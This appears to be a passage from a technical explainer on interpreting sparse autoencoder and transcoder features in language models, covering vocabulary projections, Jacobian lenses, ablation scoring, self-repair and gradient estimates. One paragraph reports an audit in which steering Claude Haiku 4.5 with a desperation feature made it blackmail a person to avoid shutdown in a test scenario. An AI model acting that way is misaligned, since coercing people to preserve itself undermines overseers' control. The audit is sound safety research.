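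The percentages depend heavily on the cutoffs. Liu and Deng set each one at the median for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, so half the features at that layer pass each check by construction. But the pattern across layers stayed nearly the same when they moved the cutoffs anywhere between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Judgments from a second language model, which wasn't shown the results of the checks, also agreed well with the classification. The spelling check is strict, so a feature that promotes "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia" would probably fail it, even though a person would see the connection at once.

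Liu and Deng then tested whether a clear list predicts a real effect. They took 100 semantic features from each layer they tested in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B and ran the model on the text that most activates each feature. They set the feature to zero and recorded the absolute change in the logit of its top token. For comparison, they removed a non-semantic feature from the same layer that was active at the same position and had a decoder vector of matching length.

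The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 for the semantic features and from 0.02 to 0.13 for the others, depending on the layer and model. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs. If the other logits don't change, a change of 0.8 multiplies or divides a token's odds by about 2.2, and a change of 7.1 by about 1,200.

VocabProj therefore identifies tokens whose logits a feature can change. But Liu and Deng chose the texts where each feature was most active, so the effects would often be smaller in ordinary text. They also measured the effect on the token that the feature promotes most, whether or not the model was about to write it. If removing a feature lowers the logit of "war" by 2 in a sentence where "war" had almost no chance of appearing, the feature has little influence on the output through that word.

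The features that fail the checks aren't idle. An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with key vectors from this and earlier positions to decide where to attend. Liu and Deng passed each decoder vector through the query and key matrices of the next layer's heads:

$$q_i^{(h)} = \text{norm}(d_i)\, W_Q^{(h)}, \qquad k_i^{(h)} = \text{norm}(d_i)\, W_K^{(h)}$$

The first vector describes how the feature changes what its position attends to, and the second describes how it changes whether later positions attend to that position. Some features stood out because they would direct nearly all of a head's attention to a few other features, or would draw a lot of attention from several. Removing them changed the attention weights more than removing matched features did, by a median ratio of between 43 and 2,161 for the query side and between 9 and 37 for the key side.

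A feature like this can change a generated word by changing which earlier word an attention head copies from. The feature's decoder vector need not resemble the generated word, so the word may be far down the VocabProj list.

### Adding the later layers

*Query Lens* extends VocabProj to include what later layers do with a feature. Because each attention or MLP step only adds to the residual stream, a small change in the stream passes through unchanged and also alters what the step adds. Write $I$ for the part that passes through and $J$ for the step's response, a matrix of slopes known as a Jacobian. The effect of a feature at layer $l$ on all the logits, per unit of activation, is then

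$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i} = W_U\left[\prod_{k>l}\left(I + J_{\text{MLP}}^{k}\right)\left(I + J_{\text{attn}}^{k}\right)\right] d_i$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and later layers multiply from the left. With only two steps left, the product expands to

$$(I + J_2)(I + J_1) = I + J_1 + J_2 + J_2 J_1$$

The term $I$ is the direct route, the only one VocabProj keeps. The other terms are the routes through the first step, through the second, and through both. The number of routes doubles with each further step, so an early feature has very many besides the direct one.

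Lee and colleagues tested the lists with 100 neutral beginnings such as "Findings show that". They steered with the feature at several strengths and found the 25 tokens that moved up most in the model's ranking. They counted how many of these were among the 25 that each method had predicted. The table gives the average percentage each method predicted, using the best of three settings for TokenChange.

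| Model | VocabProj | TokenChange | Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12.6 | 13.6 | 15.2 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 6.1 | 9.7 | 10.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8 | 8.4 | 9.3 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 8.3 | 8.9 | 9.4 |

Query Lens performed best in every comparison, and its lead over VocabProj was larger for features further from the output. The margins were small, however, and the two methods' confidence intervals overlapped for the two larger models. Even Query Lens identified only about two to four of the 25 tokens that steering promoted most.

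A list can convey the right theme without including the exact tokens. For example, "battle" and "troops" give the right idea even if steering mainly promoted "war" and "army". Lee and colleagues had a language model rate the coherence of each list from 0 to 10. The averages were between 4.1 and 5.1 for VocabProj and between 5.3 and 7.0 for Query Lens, though a coherent list, while easier to read, can still be wrong.

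Query Lens and TokenChange both run the feature's effect through the real model, but they differ in the size of the change they measure. Query Lens uses the slope at the feature's current activation, which describes very small changes. TokenChange compares two activations that may be far apart. If a later neuron responds only when the feature's activation is above 5, the slope at 1 misses that neuron's effect, while a comparison between 1 and 10 includes it.

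### Adding the later tokens

All the formulas so far concern the next token, but a feature can also influence words much further on. The Jacobian lens includes them. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic, developed it to find the concepts a model is ready to put into words. For each layer $l$ they compute

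$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{l,\,t}}\right]$$

The fraction describes how a small change in the residual stream at layer $l$ and position $t$ would change the final residual stream at position $t'$. The average covers every position $t$, every later position $t'$ in the same text, and 1,000 prompts resembling ordinary training data. This gives one matrix per layer, $J_l$, which is used in place of all the layers that follow. Gurnee and colleagues apply the lens to the model's whole internal state. To apply it to a single feature, one can replace that state with the feature's decoder vector $d_i$ and score each token $v$ as $u_v \cdot J_l d_i$.

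Replacing $J_l$ with the identity matrix $I$ turns the Jacobian lens into the logit lens. Most of the gain over the logit lens seems to come from counting later tokens, since a version that counts only the present position does just slightly better than the logit lens.

Gurnee and colleagues average over prompts deliberately, because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general readiness to use a word with how it is using the concept in that prompt, and they want only the general part. Measuring what a feature did in one text requires the particular part as well. If a feature raises the logit of "war" by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, its average effect is zero even though it changes the logit every time. A high average score also doesn't show whether the token would come next or fifty words later.

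The lens is also limited to naming concepts that correspond to a single token, and in roughly the first third of the model its results are noisy and mostly uninterpretable. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) points out that the texts chosen for the average can affect which tokens a lens predicts.

An independent replication on GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium (124 and 355 million parameters) failed. It tested how highly the Jacobian lens and the logit lens ranked the model's own top prediction on 60 new prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, and the two nearly tied at the remaining layer. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens typically ranked the model's top prediction in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it in the top 50. Computing the average from 150 passages instead of 30 changed almost nothing.

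The next-token test is not quite fair to the Jacobian lens, which is meant to show concepts the model might mention at some point. But the logit lens also did better at predicting the tokens one to five places further on. This result is harder to dismiss, because covering later tokens is what the Jacobian lens adds.

GPT-2 may be unusual, because the logit lens works better on it than on many other models, which leaves less to correct. In another test, on GPT-2 medium, the plain Jacobian lens was also worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token. This was attributed to a few very strong directions in the matrix that favour grammar and punctuation. Replacing $J_l$ with $J_l + \lambda I$ fixed much of the problem, and at layer 12 the mixture scored 0.294, against 0.275 for the logit lens. A large $\lambda$ turns the lens back into the logit lens, so most of the improvement could come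 from that shift, but the layer 12 result suggests that the Jacobian still contributed something.

Outside researchers reproduced several of the Anthropic paper's findings on a much larger model, Qwen 3.6 27B, using an average over only 25 prompts. Overall, the plain Jacobian lens seems to work poorly on GPT-2, and perhaps on small models generally, but it seems useful for generating ideas about large ones. Anyone studying a small model should check the lens against VocabProj before relying on it. None of these replications tested how well the lens predicts the effect of a single SAE feature, which would be the most relevant test here.

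### Looking at the features downstream

Features with similar token lists can behave very differently. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, asked a model for the colour of grass and examined two of the active cross-layer transcoder features. Both activated on the same token and were in similar middle layers. The top tokens in their VocabProj lists were mostly related to green, and the texts that activated them most were also similar. Suppressing feature B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing feature A had no effect.

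To tell such features apart, Goel and colleagues look at which later features each one feeds. The starting point is the virtual weight $V_{ij}$, which measures how strongly feature $i$'s decoder vector pushes on feature $j$'s encoder vector. In the simplest case it is $d_i \cdot e_j$. Virtual weights alone can mislead, because two features may be strongly connected on paper and never be on in the same text. TWERA (target-weighted expected residual attribution), which Ameisen and colleagues introduced, corrects for this by using how often and how strongly the features are active together:

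$$\text{TWERA}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j]}{\mathbb{E}[z_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

The fraction is the average activation of feature $i$, weighted most heavily where feature $j$ is most active. A virtual weight of 0.8 gives a score of zero if the two features are never active together, while a virtual weight of 0.3 gives a score of 1.2 if the weighted average activation is 4. Sorting by this score lists the features that $i$ usually promotes or suppresses in real text.

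The lists for the two green features had little in common. Feature A mainly fed features for hex codes, the six-character colour codes used in web design. Feature B fed features for naming colours in several languages, including one that promotes the word "green". This suggested that A should matter for a different question, one about hex codes. When Goel and colleagues asked the model for the hex value of green and suppressed A, the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

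They then tried the method on 10 groups of three to five features that looked alike on the usual evidence. In each group, suppressing only one of the features changed the model's answer to a given prompt. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 different kinds of evidence and had it rank the features by how likely each was to be the right one. The score is

$$\frac{\text{rank of the right feature} - 1}{\text{number of features} - 1}$$

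so 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5 on average.

| Evidence for each feature | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Activating texts | 0.457 |
| Activating texts and VocabProj tokens | 0.446 |
| Activating texts and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of five, a score of 0.457 means the right feature ranked 2.8 on average, and 0.355 means it ranked 2.4. Guessing would give 3. Downstream features help, but the model still often picked the wrong feature first. Goel and colleagues had also selected groups whose activating texts and VocabProj tokens looked alike, so those kinds of evidence were bound to do badly, and the test doesn't show that they are nearly useless for features in general. Ten groups is also a very small sample, and the researchers ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

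The same method helped with an audit of Claude Haiku 4.5. In the test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair, which gives it material for blackmail. Haiku normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. Goel and colleagues had found several features related to desperation. Most of them fed features for discussing desperation, but one fed features that suggested acting on it, so the downstream list identified the right candidate before anyone ran the steering experiment. Only that feature made the model blackmail when used for steering.

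### Using a general reading on a particular text

Suppose VocabProj puts "war" at the top of the war feature's list, and TWERA shows that the war feature feeds a "say war" feature. If the war feature was on at the second "trade" in the tariff sentence, it is reasonable to guess that it helped produce "war". The guess is stronger when methods with different weaknesses agree. VocabProj misses the later layers, while TokenChange includes them but forces the feature to an artificial value, so a token that tops both lists is less likely to be an artefact of either method.

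The war feature's influence on the tariff sentence is still a guess. Green feature A was on before the model answered "Green", and green-related tokens topped the list of tokens it promotes, but suppressing it didn't change the answer. The only way to test the guess is to remove the war feature from the tariff sentence and measure the change.

A word's absence from the list is even weaker evidence, since a feature can also act through attention. A researcher who uses the list to choose which words to test will find only the kind of influence it predicts. A safer method is to write down the guess, then measure the effect on every word the model generated after the feature became active.

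## Removing the feature and rescoring the text

A researcher can test the guess about "war" by removing the war feature from the tariff sentence, without changing any of its words, and recording how the model's predictions change. Faster methods only estimate this result, so researchers check them against it.

### The procedure

1. Let the model generate the text, and save the exact tokens along with the prompt.
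2. Run the model once on the saved text and store the log-probability of each token given the tokens before it.
3. Run the model again on the same tokens. At the feature's layer, subtract the feature's contribution from the residual stream at the source position, and let the remaining layers run on the result.
4. Store the new log-probabilities and subtract them from the old ones.

If $h_s$ is the residual stream at the source position, step 3 replaces it with

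$$h'_s = h_s - (z_{i,s} - \beta_i)\, d_i$$

and step 4 gives the effect $E_i(s \to t)$ on the log-probability of each later token.

For a transcoder feature, the researcher subtracts the contribution from the MLP layer's output instead. A cross-layer transcoder feature needs a separate subtraction at every layer it writes to.

Some invented results for the tariff sentence, with the war feature removed at the second "trade":

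| Token | Probability with the feature | Probability without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "war" | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| "," | 0.55 | 0.56 | −0.02 |
| "steel" | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| "prices" | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.03 |

The score for "steel" is almost as high as the score for "war", although the probability of "steel" fell by only two percentage points. Changes in log-probability reflect proportional change, so it helps to look at the probabilities as well.

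One extra run scores every later token. Because the text already exists, the model can process all positions at once and predict the next token at each, instead of needing a new run for each token as it does when generating text. But each combination of feature and source position needs its own run. A 500-token text with 50 active features per token would take 25,000 extra runs for one layer, so researchers often use gradients to estimate the scores.

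Attention only moves information forwards, so the scores for the source token and everything before it must be zero, apart from rounding. Any other result means the code has a bug.

Scores from one text don't carry over to another. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same SAE features in many contexts and found that few of them changed the logits in a consistent direction, because the later layers processed the same decoder vector differently depending on the context.

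### Keeping the reconstruction error

An SAE only approximates the residual stream, so $h_s = \hat{h}_s + \varepsilon_s$, where $\hat{h}_s$ is its reconstruction and $\varepsilon_s$ is the error. A natural way to write the code is to encode the residual stream, set the feature to zero, decode the result and put it back into the model. With a baseline of zero, this gives

$$\hat{h}_s - z_{i,s}\, d_i = h_s - z_{i,s}\, d_i - \varepsilon_s$$

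The model has now lost both the feature and the error. Suppose that putting the plain reconstruction into the model lowers the probability of "war" from 0.70 to 0.60, and that removing the feature as well lowers it to 0.45. Comparing 0.70 with 0.45 gives a score of 0.44, but only 0.29 of that comes from removing the feature, which lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.45.

Subtracting the feature's contribution directly from $h_s$ avoids the problem. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) makes an equivalent edit by adding the difference between the edited and unedited reconstructions to the original state. The reconstruction error stays in place because neither reconstruction includes it.

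Hoang and colleagues add the reconstruction error back when they measure accuracy. To study changes in logits, they leave it out and compare the reconstruction with and without the feature. This comparison also isolates the feature, but omitting the error changes the model's internal state even before the feature is removed. Keeping the error is therefore better for text that the original model wrote.

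Studies that replace a model's MLPs with transcoders also rely on error terms. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that these terms add back whatever the transcoders miss, so the replacement reproduces the original model exactly on a fixed prompt. The exact match is therefore not evidence that the features are accurate.

### Comparing the result with other features

Removing any active feature disturbs the model a little, so a score of 0.36 is more informative if removing other features of equal size changes the log-probability much less. A feature's size here is the length of the vector the researcher subtracts, which is $|z_{j,s}|\,\lVert d_j \rVert$ when the baseline is zero. If 20 other features active at the second "trade" have similar sizes, and removing each changes the log-probability of "war" by at most 0.05, the war feature's effect is unusually large. If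 removing several of them changes it by 0.3, the prediction was probably sensitive to almost any disturbance.

Hoang and colleagues ran such a comparison on Gemma 2 2B. In one task, the prompt assigned labels to groups of words, and the model had to give the right label for a new list. They used only examples that the model had answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing nine selected features at the last position lowered it to 18.4%. They also removed 20 random sets of nine features, matched for how often and how strongly the features were active, and accuracy averaged 93.6%. The effect was smaller in a copying task with a different SAE, where removing the selected features lowered accuracy to 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for the random sets.

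Comparing against random features sometimes overturns the conclusion that the chosen features were especially important. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) tested SAE features in a recurrent model that solves Sudokus and mazes. Removing the most active features lowered performance by about 3%, but removing the same number of random features lowered it just as much.

The comparison should use real features, because random directions can be too weak a baseline. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) describes an earlier finding that SAE errors harm a model more than random vectors of the same length. The gap disappeared when later work replaced the random vectors with differences between two of the model's own internal states. For similar reasons, Liu and Deng compared each feature with another that was active at the same position.

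### When later layers make up for the loss

The score for "war" may understate what the feature supplied. In the earlier example, a token with a probability of 0.70 fell to 0.17 when it lost a feature that had added 2.4 to its logit. If later layers restore 1.5 of the lost 2.4, the logit falls by only 0.9, and the odds, originally 2.33, become

$$2.33 \times e^{-0.9} \approx 0.95$$

which gives a probability of 0.49. The score is 0.36, about a quarter of the 1.39 it would have been without the repair.

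Early studies found this self-repair by removing parts of a model and looking for changes in other parts. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reviews the main ones. In GPT-2 small, some attention heads complete a sentence by copying a name from earlier in the text. When researchers removed them, backup heads copied the name instead, and heads that had been working against the name weakened. McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between whole layers and named it the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda traced part of self-repair to the model's final rescaling step, which divides the residual stream by its size. Removing one contribution can shrink the stream and so scale up what remains. They traced another part to a small number of neurons, and concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

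Ahmad and colleagues argue that most apparent repair occurs because certain later units constantly counteract an earlier one. When a researcher removes the earlier unit, the later units stop counteracting it, which looks like a repair.

They tested this on four models that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the difference between the logits for the two answers. The team changed these core neurons in steps. On their scale, a dose $\lambda$ of 1 is the neuron's normal activation, −1 is its activation on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much each later unit $r$ contributed to the right answer:

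$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ is negative for a counterweight, which opposes the answer less as the core neuron's signal weakens. Of the 81 later units that the core could affect, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at doses in between, with a typical error of 9% of each unit's range. A backup that stays off until the signal is nearly gone would not have followed a straight line. The experiments cover only one task and one output token, so counterweights may be less common in ordinary generated text.

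The two accounts match the earlier distinction between erasure and self-repair. If a counterweight was already subtracting 1.5, the feature's net contribution was 0.9. If a backup started only after the removal, the feature contributed 2.4, and 0.9 measures only how much the model depended on it.

Removing half of the feature can help distinguish the counterweight from the backup. With the counterweight, the logit should fall by 0.45, half as much as when the whole feature is removed. If the backup comes on only when most of the feature is gone, the logit should fall by 1.2.

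*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) supports the idea of standing opposition. It finds that layers correct earlier ones in ordinary runs, several times on nearly every token. But dormant backups may exist too. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for them by removing the main components and then checking which others have become more important. This method recovered the known backup heads in GPT-2 small. The paper also proves that measuring components individually in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant part. In the same GPT-2 circuit, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test were counterweights, and the other three did not follow their law.

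### Values the model never reaches

The same scale shows how a baseline can do more than remove a signal. Suppose a neuron has an activation of $a_1$ on the real text and $a_2$ on its counterpart. Setting it to a value $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2v - a_1 - a_2}{a_1 - a_2}$$

If the activations are 4 and 2, setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −3, which is well beyond the value for the opposite answer and probably outside the range the model normally uses. Ahmad and colleagues show that the average activation is neutral across a balanced set of texts but can be far from neutral for a particular pair.

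For a sparse feature that is at 6 on one text and off on the other, setting it to zero gives a dose of exactly −1, a value the model does reach. Removing a feature can still create a combination of features that the model doesn't normally produce. If two features always activate together and their decoder vectors nearly cancel, removing one leaves the other's full contribution in a direction where the model normally has almost none.

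### When two features do the same job

Suppose a later layer adds 2.4 to the logit of "war" if either feature A or feature B is active. Removing only one of them leaves the probability of "war" at 0.70, so each feature scores zero, but removing both lowers it to 0.17. Both features were active in the original run, unlike a backup feature that becomes active only when another is removed.

The interaction between them compares all four combinations. If $g$ is the amount added to the logit, then

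$$g(A,B) - g(A) - g(B) + g(\text{neither}) = 2.4 - 2.4 - 2.4 + 0 = -2.4$$

A result of zero would mean that the two features' separate effects add up to their joint effect. Testing every pair takes a lot of compute, because 50 active features form 1,225 pairs. Removing one high-interest feature, rescoring the others and checking which scores have grown takes less.

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how common such interactions are. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active SAE features at one position and removed 384 random subsets of them, keeping the SAE's error and all other features in place. They used 256 of the results to fit a formula that adds up the features' individual effects, and tested it on the other 128. Their main measure, the share of variation that the individual effects can't explain, was above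 zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and task, but often small. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral 7B, it was about 2%. Adding pairs of features to the formula improved its ranking of the subsets in all 18 main comparisons, raising the average rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.996.

These results suggest that individual effects usually give a good approximation, at least among features at one layer and position. But a low share doesn't rule out redundancy. For features A and B above, the formula misses only a third of the variation, even though both individual scores in the full text are zero. This is because A has no effect when B is present but a large effect in the random subsets that leave B out. The test also wouldn't detect redundancy between layers or positions.

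### A large test on single-token features

The largest ablation study of this kind uses single-token features, whose meaning is unusually clear. Each activates on one word, such as "Paris", and its variants. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched 3.9 million features from six models for these in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*. The features came from three families of SAEs, which different teams had trained in different ways.

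The team ran the models on 4,096 passages of web text, removed each single-token feature wherever it was active, and measured the change in the logit of the feature's own token. They subtracted the feature's contribution directly, so the SAE's error stayed in place. For comparison, they removed random features from the same SAE whose average activations were within a factor of two of the single-token feature's.

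The test covered 208 layers across seven combinations of model and SAE. In 178 layers (86%), removing single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than removing the random features. The last column below gives the share of features whose token kept a similar rank after the removal (at most about twice its old rank).

| Model and SAE family | Layers with a significant effect | Tokens that kept a similar rank |
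|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B, GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B, GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 96% |

Significant effects were often small. Removing features for ordinary nouns, about half of the total, lowered the logit by 0.06 on average, and only 13% of them changed it by more than 0.1. Removing features for numbers lowered it by 0.52. On Gemma 2 2B with GemmaScope, the average effect grew from 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers to 0.26 in the last. Removing early features had little effect on the final logit but disturbed the layers in between much more.

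Cho and colleagues call the last column "recovery" and attribute it to other features compensating. But they compute the rank from the residual stream at the same layer, before any later layer has run. The column therefore shows that the rest of the residual stream already carried the token, which is redundancy rather than self-repair.

The paper concludes that a feature's causal role depends on the SAE family. LlamaScope features look more redundant than the rest, but the full-depth tests used LlamaScope only on the Llama and DeepSeek models, so the models could explain the difference. Comparisons within one model give firmer evidence. On Gemma 3 1B, switching from GemmaScope to BatchTopK doubled the number of significant layers. The team advises repeating the ablations after switching SAEs.

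When the "Paris" feature is active, the text has usually just mentioned Paris, so the study's test measures whether the feature makes the model more likely to write "Paris" again. It doesn't measure how much the feature affected the words that actually followed.

### Is the feature a real part of the model?

All these tests assume that the dictionary's features are units the model uses. Even if they aren't, subtracting a feature's vector is a valid experiment on the original model, because it shows what happens when that vector is missing. But the vector may not be a complete and separate piece of the model's computation.

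Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the model's internal state can predict about half of the SAE error vector, which suggests that the error contains features the SAE hasn't learned. The rest hardly shrinks in larger SAEs. Removing either part harms the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size. In preliminary work on small circuits of features, *What Is the Functional Role of SAE Errors?* found that removing the errors in the residual stream did much more damage than removing those in MLP and attention outputs, and it suggests that the errors may hold intermediate steps of a computation. If the error contains part of the war signal, that part remains after the war feature is removed, and the score is too low.

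Transcoders raise a different worry, because they imitate a step of the computation. They could produce the right output in the wrong way. Chris Olah of Anthropic gives a simple example in an informal note, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025). The original network computes the absolute value of each input number separately:

$$y_k = \text{ReLU}(x_k) + \text{ReLU}(-x_k)$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs learns the same solution. But when about 5% of the training examples are one repeated input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, the transcoder also learns a feature for that whole input. Using one feature instead of three makes its activations sparser. Removing this feature would make the three outputs appear to have a common cause, although the original network computes them independently.

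Olah got rid of the false feature by also training the transcoder to match the network's Jacobian. He has low confidence in the results and doubts that a perfect match is desirable in a real model, where superposition would blur the Jacobian.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that cross-layer transcoders have a built-in tendency to make such errors. In an example detailed in a blog version, the researchers built a two-layer network that checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. The first layer makes the two comparisons, and a neuron in the second combines them. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output perfectly without using any second-layer features, because its first-layer features worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. But when the second-layer neuron is removed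 from the real network, the network can no longer produce the right answer.

They attribute this to the sparsity penalty. When a feature is already active, having it write to more layers adds little to the penalty, while activating a new feature in a later layer adds more. Under one common penalty, a feature that writes equally strongly to 16 layers is penalized only four times as much as one that writes to a single layer.

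The team studied why Gemma 2 2B writes "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in a well-known software licence. Separate transcoders for each layer revealed features in late layers that promote present-tense verbs. Suppressing these features changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The cross-layer transcoder had no matching features and suggested that the model had memorised the phrase.

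One reader replied that the toy example matters only if the transcoder makes wrong predictions on new inputs. Another said the licence example may just be a missed feature. The researchers answered that a circuit should show how the model reaches its output, and that their theory predicts such misses. They accept that they don't know the true mechanism in Gemma, so the cross-layer transcoder could be right. They also proposed applying a separate penalty for each layer a feature writes to. A reader who tried something similar on Qwen 3 saw little change in how features were spread across layers.

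A test on a better-understood mechanism gave mixed results. GPT-2 small can complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, and earlier work had identified neurons that promote years after the starting one. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the AI company Goodfire found cross-layer transcoder features that responded to large numbers and promoted later years. But one of the most influential features barely depended on the starting year, and could promote 62 even when the starting year ended in 90.

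*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares the features of 13 transcoders with the neurons of the MLPs they imitate, and reports that many features closely copy single neurons. In late layers, these features made up around half of all feature activations.

The remaining features look less reliable. In Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. The neuron-like features alone gave the same similarity, while the others gave only 0.05. Retraining a million-feature transcoder from a different random start reproduced only about 22,000 of its features, nearly half of them neuron-like.

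But transcoders also captured concepts that neurons missed. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature responded most strongly to the phrase itself in 76% of cases, compared with almost none for neurons. In one example, the transcoder had a clear feature for "red" where the model used three neurons with mixed meanings. The researchers aren't sure that the model represents such concepts as separate units. They also measured only local slopes, and a feature whose slopes match poorly could still have a large effect when removed.

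For an MLP, a researcher can avoid some of these doubts by removing neurons directly. The layer's output is an exact sum of its neurons' contributions, so there is no reconstruction error, although the choice of baseline matters more. To test a feature that doesn't match any neuron, the researcher can train a second dictionary from a different random start, find the closest feature and rescore the same text with that feature removed. If removing each of the two features gives very different scores for "war", the result depends on the dictionary.

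## Estimating the effect with gradients

Removing features one at a time would take 25,000 runs for a single layer on the 500-token text in the previous section. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, can estimate all of those effects together. It starts from one number at the model's output and works back through the layers, computing how much a small change in each internal value would change that number. Each backward pass takes roughly as much computation as two ordinary runs.

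### The first-order estimate

Keep the text fixed and treat the prediction $m_t$ as a function of a single activation $z_{i,s}$. A Taylor expansion around the feature's actual activation gives the prediction at the baseline:

$$m_t(\beta_i) = m_t(z_{i,s}) - (z_{i,s}-\beta_i)\frac{\partial m_t}{\partial z_{i,s}} + \frac{1}{2}(z_{i,s}-\beta_i)^2\frac{\partial^2 m_t}{\partial z_{i,s}^2} - \dots$$

Subtracting this from $m_t(z_{i,s})$ gives the effect of removing the feature:

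$$E_i(s \to t) = (z_{i,s}-\beta_i)\frac{\partial m_t}{\partial z_{i,s}} - \frac{1}{2}(z_{i,s}-\beta_i)^2\frac{\partial^2 m_t}{\partial z_{i,s}^2} + \dots$$

The first-order estimate is the change in activation times the gradient. It is exact if the prediction changes linearly between the baseline and the actual activation. Researchers call it attribution patching, particularly when the baseline comes from another prompt.

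The feature adds $z_{i,s}\,d_i$ to the residual stream $h_s$, so by the chain rule its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial m_t}{\partial z_{i,s}} = d_i \cdot \nabla_{h_s} m_t$$

One backward pass gives $\nabla_{h_s} m_t$ for every layer and every position. Each feature's score then takes a dot product and a multiplication.

### The CircuitLens formula

CircuitLens, the method of Golimblevskaia and colleagues that includes output-centric analysis, applies this estimate to the logit of each token the model wrote. The logit is $u_{y_t} \cdot h_{\text{final},\,t-1}$, the product of the token's unembedding vector and the final residual stream at the position before it. If $J_{s \to t-1}$ is the Jacobian describing how a small change in the residual stream at the source changes that final residual stream, a feature with activation $z_{i,s}$ and a baseline of zero scores

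$$A_i(s \to t) = z_{i,s}\; u_{y_t}^{\top}\, J_{s \to t-1}\, d_i$$

The formula carries the feature's decoder vector through the later layers to the position that predicts the token, then compares the result with the token's unembedding vector. Golimblevskaia and colleagues write it with a single position index. The form with two positions follows Ameisen and colleagues, whose Jacobian Golimblevskaia and colleagues adopt.

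To compute $J$, they treat attention weights, rescaling factors and activation functions as constants. With only one attention layer left, and leaving out the rescaling, this gives

$$J_{s \to t-1} = \mathbb{1}[s = t-1]\, I + \sum_h a^{(h)}_{t-1,\,s}\, W_{OV}^{(h)}$$

The first term is the residual stream passing straight through, which is possible only if the source is the position making the prediction. In the second term, $a^{(h)}_{t-1,\,s}$ is head $h$'s attention weight on the source, and $W_{OV}^{(h)}$ is the matrix that transforms what the head copies. With more layers, more of these terms are multiplied together.

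Treating an activation function as constant could mean fixing each later MLP's output, as Ameisen and colleagues do, so that no influence passes through the MLP. It could also mean fixing the ratio of each neuron's output to its input, which lets influence through. The two can give quite different scores, so a report should state which one it uses. With the MLP outputs fixed, the score is exactly the frozen effect $\text{FE}_i$ defined earlier. It is an approximation only when used to estimate the total effect.

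Suppose the model writes "The fare cuts meant war again" and the war feature has an activation of 4 at "cuts". The gain, $u_{y_t}^{\top} J_{s \to t-1}\, d_i$, is the change in the logit of token $y_t$ per unit of activation.

| Generated token | Gain | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "meant" | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| "war" | 0.60 | 2.4 |
| "again" | 0.05 | 0.2 |

Assuming the other logits stay the same, the feature multiplied the odds of "war" by about 11 and those of "again" by about 1.2. The model predicts "war" at the position of "meant", so an attention head must have carried the feature's influence there from "cuts".

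Neurons often influence predictions at later positions, at least in early layers. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, scored every neuron's contribution to each token of 100 web documents. More than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most was at an earlier position than the position where the model made the prediction.

### What the frozen parts leave out

An attention head's output is a weighted sum $\sum_j a_j v_j$ of vectors from earlier positions. A small change inside the model alters it in two ways:

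$$\sum_j a_j\, \Delta v_j + \sum_j \Delta a_j\, v_j$$

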